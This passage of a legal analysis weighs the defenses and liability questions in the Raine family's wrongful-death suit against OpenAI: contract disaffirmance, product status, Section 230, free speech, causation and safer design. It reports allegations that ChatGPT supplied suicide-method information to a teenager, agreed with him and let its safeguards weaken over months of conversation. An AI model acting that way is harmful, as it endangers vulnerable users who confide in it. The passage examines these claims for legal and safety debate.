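All these provisions also depend on whether Adam's contract is enforceable. Section 6710 of California's Family Code lets minors disaffirm, or cancel, most contracts before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterward. If the minor dies within that period, the heirs or personal representative can disaffirm the contract instead. Adam's parents therefore appear to have the right to cancel his agreement with OpenAI. They may not need to give separate notice, since a California appeals court held in *Coughenour v. Del Taco* (2020) that a former employee's lawsuit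 was enough to disaffirm an arbitration agreement she had signed at 16.

OpenAI could object that a minor can't accept the benefits of a service and reject its conditions. A federal court in Illinois accepted this argument in 2012 against teenagers who kept using Facebook while trying to escape one clause of its terms. The argument is weaker here because nobody is still using Adam's account. OpenAI's position is also a little inconsistent, because it says Adam wasn't allowed to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent but wants to hold him to the contract he made by using it.

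Adam's contract with OpenAI normally wouldn't bind his parents in their own claim for wrongful death, because a contract normally binds only the people who make it. But in *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a release signed by a 19-year-old who drowned in a scuba class did affect his family's claim. An appeals court held that the release couldn't waive the claim but could still defeat it, because he had agreed to accept the risk of the instructors' negligence. OpenAI might argue that the words "at your sole risk" have the same effect. However, the diver was an adult, his release concerned the dangers of diving, and the argument fails if the Raines disaffirm Adam's contract.

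A contractual limit on liability would not help OpenAI against the strict liability claims in any case. The California Supreme Court held in *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964) that such limits did not affect a seller's strict liability for a defective product. California's Civil Code also bars companies from using contracts to escape responsibility for fraud or willful injury, though the parents would first have to prove one or the other.

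The terms also include a mandatory arbitration clause, which would send disputes to a private arbitrator. OpenAI is not known to have invoked it against the Raines, and would probably find that difficult after a year of litigating in court. OpenAI can still use the terms as evidence that it warned Adam. To weigh that evidence, it would help to know whether he ever read them.

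## The legal questions a court must decide

The defenses based on misuse and the terms of use are unlikely to end the case on their own. The outcome probably depends more on four questions that no California appeals court is known to have answered for a chatbot. Judge Schulman's answers would matter beyond the Raines' suit because the coordinated proceeding had grown to 33 suits by December 1, 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

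The trial judge must follow the California Supreme Court, the published decisions of the state's Courts of Appeal and, on federal law, the US Supreme Court. Rulings by other trial judges, lower federal courts and courts in other states may persuade him but don't bind him. Nearly all the rulings on chatbots and social media so far come from these courts.

### Is ChatGPT a product?

In the coordinated proceeding, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If Judge Schulman agrees, the strict liability claims fail. OpenAI's best argument is that subscribers receive answers on request rather than something they own, and that product liability law doesn't generally cover ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom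 guide as a product after two readers relied on it and became seriously ill.

The parents can reply that OpenAI releases one design to millions of people who can't inspect it, and that only OpenAI can fix it. Those are the usual reasons for holding manufacturers strictly liable. Even the judges in *Winter* suggested that software might be a product.

There is little binding law. In *Pierson v. Sharp Memorial Hospital* (1989), a California appeals court held that strict liability doesn't apply when the customer's main purpose is to obtain a service. That helps OpenAI, but a hospital stay is very different from a mass-market app.

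*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the parents' best precedent, though it is only persuasive, not binding. Megan Garcia sued in a Florida federal court after her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI's chatbots, died by suicide. The company argued that product liability law does not apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas", according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as Law360 reported in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

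Under that distinction, ChatGPT's memory, its human-like manner and the lack of an automatic stop are design features. Information about suicide methods looks more like an idea or expression, so the Raines would have to argue that it reached Adam because of a design failure. Judge Conway's order gives them some support, since she wrote that the harmful interactions in *Garcia* were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

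No appeals court reviewed her decision, because she refused to certify an early appeal and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies did not admit liability in the filings, Fortune (2026) reported. *Garcia* is therefore one trial judge's ruling, made at a stage when she had to assume the mother's allegations were true.

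California trial judges have been less receptive. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), one judge dismissed a negligent-design claim because Facebook was "more akin to a service than a product". That October, in the state's coordinated *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court rejected the strict liability claims but let ordinary negligence claims continue. In similar cases, a federal judge in California instead considered separately whether each disputed feature was a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the same approach, which lets plaintiffs proceed "without winning a global definitional fight".

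If the court ruled for OpenAI, the Raines would still have their negligence claims, though they might have to recast their negligent-design claim as one about carelessness in running a service. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) therefore overstates the effect on their case when it says such a ruling would be "dispositive". Judge Schulman must first decide whether the alleged harm came from features that OpenAI built into ChatGPT or only from the ideas in particular replies. Only an appeals court could then settle the matter for all the California cases.

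### Do Section 230 or the First Amendment bar the claims?

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider" (quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability*). Congress defined a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. If a customer posts a false review of a restaurant, the restaurant can generally sue the customer but not the review site.

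ChatGPT's replies fit this test badly because no other person wrote them. OpenAI could argue that the model learned from text that other people wrote and responded to prompts that Adam wrote, so it worked like an elaborate search engine. But the model composes new sentences, and OpenAI trained it to do so, which probably makes OpenAI responsible for them at least "in part". "Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output," the law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer also discuss why the statute does not protect AI-generated content. OpenAI would have a better defense for any passage that ChatGPT copied from someone else's web page.

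Two binding California decisions address the scope of Section 230 immunity. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the state Supreme Court read Section 230 broadly, but the defendant had reposted another person's article. In *Lee v. Amazon* (2022), an appeals court ruled that immunity does not apply merely because a claim would not exist without someone else's content.

In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), Judge Kuhl relied on *Lee* to let a young woman's negligence case against Meta, Google and ByteDance proceed toward trial. The plaintiff, K.G.M., said that features such as infinite scroll had harmed her. Meta argued that infinite scroll had only led her to other people's posts. Judge Kuhl replied that a feature could itself cause harm, and left the jury to decide whether the design or the posts had injured K.G.M.

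In March 2026, juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico found against social-media companies on this kind of theory, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026) described. The awards totaled more than $381 million, but appeals courts have not settled whether the theory is sound, according to Claims Journal (2026). The Raines have an easier case on Section 230 than K.G.M. did, because she had to separate the platforms' design from posts that users had written, while they can argue that OpenAI is responsible for ChatGPT's words as well as its design.

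The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. If ChatGPT's replies are OpenAI's own words, Section 230 doesn't cover them, but OpenAI has a better claim that they are speech. It can also argue that users have a right to receive them. Its most helpful binding precedent is *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which parents sued Ozzy Osbourne and his record company after their 19-year-old son died by suicide. A California appeals court held that the First Amendment protected the songs because they weren't directed at causing imminent suicide and weren't likely to cause it.

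The parents can argue that a record heard by thousands of people differs from private replies to one teenager who, they allege, had disclosed his plans. They can also cite *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), where the California Supreme Court upheld liability against a radio station whose contest led teenagers to race on public roads, with fatal results. The court rejected the station's First Amendment defense. *Weirum* shows that liability for words is possible, but *McCollum* is still an obstacle, especially for the parts of the Raines' case about what ChatGPT wrote.

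In *Garcia*, Judge Conway allowed Character.AI to invoke its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" that its chatbots' output was speech, though she left open a different answer later. The free-speech group FIRE's case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis "cursory". That criticism seems fair, because readers understand ChatGPT's sentences as language whether or not a person wrote them. A ruling that they aren't speech would be vulnerable on appeal.

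The Raines might do better to argue that the Constitution doesn't protect speech that helps commit a crime, but courts elsewhere have disagreed about how that rule applies to suicide. Massachusetts's highest court upheld a young woman's manslaughter conviction for pressuring her boyfriend to kill himself (*Commonwealth v. Carter*, 2019). Minnesota's highest court allowed prosecution for assisting suicide but struck down bans on advising or encouraging it (*State v. Melchert-Dinkel*, 2014). The defendants in both cases were people with their own intentions, and it is much harder to say whose intention lies behind a chatbot's reply.

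The known rulings from 2026 don't resolve this. On July 24, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation suit over statements by Google's chatbot, relying on ordinary defamation law and postponing the novel questions about AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A federal judge in California held that algorithms that predict what users will find interesting aren't protected speech, as Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reported. Unlike ChatGPT, which writes sentences, those algorithms choose among posts.

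A suit over a shooting at Florida State University could produce a ruling closer to *Raine*. A victim's widow has asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's free-speech defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No decision is known.

The Section 230 defense would fail if the court found that OpenAI helped create ChatGPT's replies. The free-speech question would depend on whether the parents could prove their case from ChatGPT's design alone, without asking a jury to punish OpenAI for the ideas ChatGPT expressed.

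### Can a company be liable for a suicide?

Under California's standard jury instruction, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. A defendant's conduct ordinarily doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it, which makes Adam's earlier history important.

California's older cases on suicide give OpenAI another argument. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeals court explained that a negligent defendant is not liable if the person who died understood the act and could have controlled the impulse, because the suicide then counts as an independent cause. But the defendant can be liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. The rule is easier for families to meet when the defendant meant to cause serious distress, because the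 distress need only have been a substantial factor in the suicide.

The Raines don't bring a claim for intentionally causing distress, so their negligence claims probably need evidence of an uncontrollable impulse, which could be difficult to provide. A federal appeals court applied *Tate* in *Corales v. Bennett* (2009) and rejected negligence claims over the suicide of a 14-year-old whom a school official had threatened with punishment. The decision shows that a court may apply the rule to a young teenager, but it isn't binding on Judge Schulman. The facts also differ, because the official had spoken to the boy once, whereas the Raines describe months of daily conversations.

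California also recognizes a duty to prevent suicide in some relationships, such as between a hospital and its psychiatric patients. OpenAI can cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), where the state Supreme Court refused to impose that duty on pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man. The court worried that liability would discourage people from offering such help. That concern applies less to a company selling subscriptions. The parents also allege that ChatGPT made Adam worse, which is different from failing to prevent his suicide.

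OpenAI makes a similar argument in the Florida State case, where it says it couldn't have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Its position is weaker in *Raine* because the person who died was its own user and, by his parents' account, had written about suicide many times.

Strict liability may let the parents avoid the rule in *Tate*, which concerned negligence. In product cases, a later act usually breaks the chain of causation only if it was unforeseeable. The parents can argue that the design was defective because it created a risk of suicide, so the suicide can't relieve OpenAI of liability for the defect. OpenAI would answer that a voluntary suicide breaks the chain under any theory of liability. No known California appellate decision settles this question for a chatbot.

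The parents can draw on K.G.M.'s case for their argument about warnings. K.G.M.'s mother testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known the dangers. Judge Kuhl held that a jury should decide whether a warning would have made a difference, even though K.G.M. hadn't read Instagram's terms of service. Adam's parents could give similar testimony, though a jury might wonder how many parents would have stopped a teenager from using a homework tool in 2024.

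Psychiatric evidence about Adam's condition in his last weeks would help most in deciding causation. Experts would have to address whether he could still control the suicidal impulse and whether he would probably have lived without ChatGPT's alleged defects, both of which are hard to establish after a death.

If OpenAI loses on causation, shared fault could still reduce what it pays. Under Civil Code section 1431.2, a defendant pays only its own share of non-economic losses, such as loss of companionship. It may still have to pay other wrongdoers' shares of economic losses, such as funeral costs.

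In a hypothetical case, a jury assigns 50% of the fault to a chatbot company, 20% to the user who died and 30% to a second company that nobody sued.

| Kind of loss | Jury's total | Calculation | First company owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | $1 million | Total minus the user's 20% | $800,000 |
| Non-economic | $5 million | The company's own 50% | $2.5 million |
| Total | $6 million | | $3.3 million |

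The company could try to recover part of the $800,000 from the second company. If the jury instead assigned the 30% to a parent who was suing, that share would also reduce the parent's economic recovery. Most of the damages in a case about a child's death are usually non-economic, so OpenAI could save a lot of money even if it shifted only part of the blame to others.

### Was a safer design feasible?

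OpenAI's changes after the suit are some of the parents' best evidence that the company could have done more. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let families link accounts, set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT, turn off its memory and receive alerts about possible acute distress. That month it also began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before replying. In January 2026 it began using age prediction to apply extra protections to accounts that probably belong to minors, and on February 13 it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

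The parents' criticism that the controls are superficial is fair, but it doesn't apply to the routing or age prediction, which work without any action by a parent. The controls are still relevant at trial, because an alert that OpenAI could add within weeks of the suit was probably feasible before Adam died.

There is some evidence that the newer models give better answers. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. In OpenAI's automated tests, the update met the company's standards 91% of the time, against 77% for the earlier GPT-5. These figures measure only replies in tests, and no known public study shows that the changes reduced suicides or attempts. One of the newer San Francisco suits concerns a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, after all of the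 changes. His family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, Focal News reported.

The answer to the product question will partly determine whether a jury hears about the changes. Evidence Code section 1151 bars the use of later safety measures to prove negligence, so that companies don't delay repairs for fear of lawsuits. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the section doesn't apply to strict liability. The court allowed the jury to hear that a vehicle manufacturer had switched to a stronger metal for its gearboxes after an accident. It reasoned that a mass manufacturer would be foolish to leave a defect in place and invite more claims.

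*Ault* binds Judge Schulman. If the strict liability claims reach trial, the parents can use OpenAI's changes to prove a defect. If only the negligence claims remain, they would need to offer the evidence for another purpose, such as rebutting a claim by OpenAI that it couldn't have made the changes earlier.

OpenAI could make that claim about some of them. The relevant time is when it supplied the product to Adam, and better models came later. It could also argue that nobody can correct a language model the way an engineer replaces a part. National Law Review cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in April 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a model "chooses certain words over others". This is a reasonable objection to the demand that OpenAI train GPT-4o never to fail. It is much less convincing against parental alerts, human review or limits on long conversations,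 which a company can add without fully understanding the model.

Since January 2026, California law has barred AI developers from arguing as a defense that their system caused the harm autonomously. It is unclear whether the law covers a death in 2025.

The hardest design question is whether ChatGPT should have ended the conversations, as the parents say. Clinicians have good reasons to worry about that, since a person who is cut off after disclosing suicidal thoughts may feel rejected and not contact anyone else. Talking about suicide also doesn't seem to be harmful in itself. In a 2005 trial with 2,342 high school students in New York State, the psychologist Madelyn Gould and her colleagues found that asking about suicidal thoughts did not increase distress or suicidal thinking. But the trial tested a screening questionnaire, so its findings may not apply to months of conversation with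 software that tends to agree with its users.

The clinical argument for ending the conversation is that a chatbot can't do what a crisis counselor does. Counselors also keep callers talking, but they are trained to assess the danger and can arrange emergency help. ChatGPT could keep a teenager talking without doing either, even as its safeguards weakened. A chatbot that is always available may also make it easier to avoid telling a parent or doctor.

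A chatbot can refuse to give information about suicide methods without ending the conversation, and few clinicians would object to such a refusal. A design could combine these refusals with brief support and a handover to a trained person. Experts could test this by running Adam's sealed conversations through safeguards that were available in early 2025, to see when each would have intervened and how often it would have interrupted other users needlessly. The test couldn't show how Adam would have responded, but it would give a jury much better evidence of feasibility than OpenAI's later announcements.
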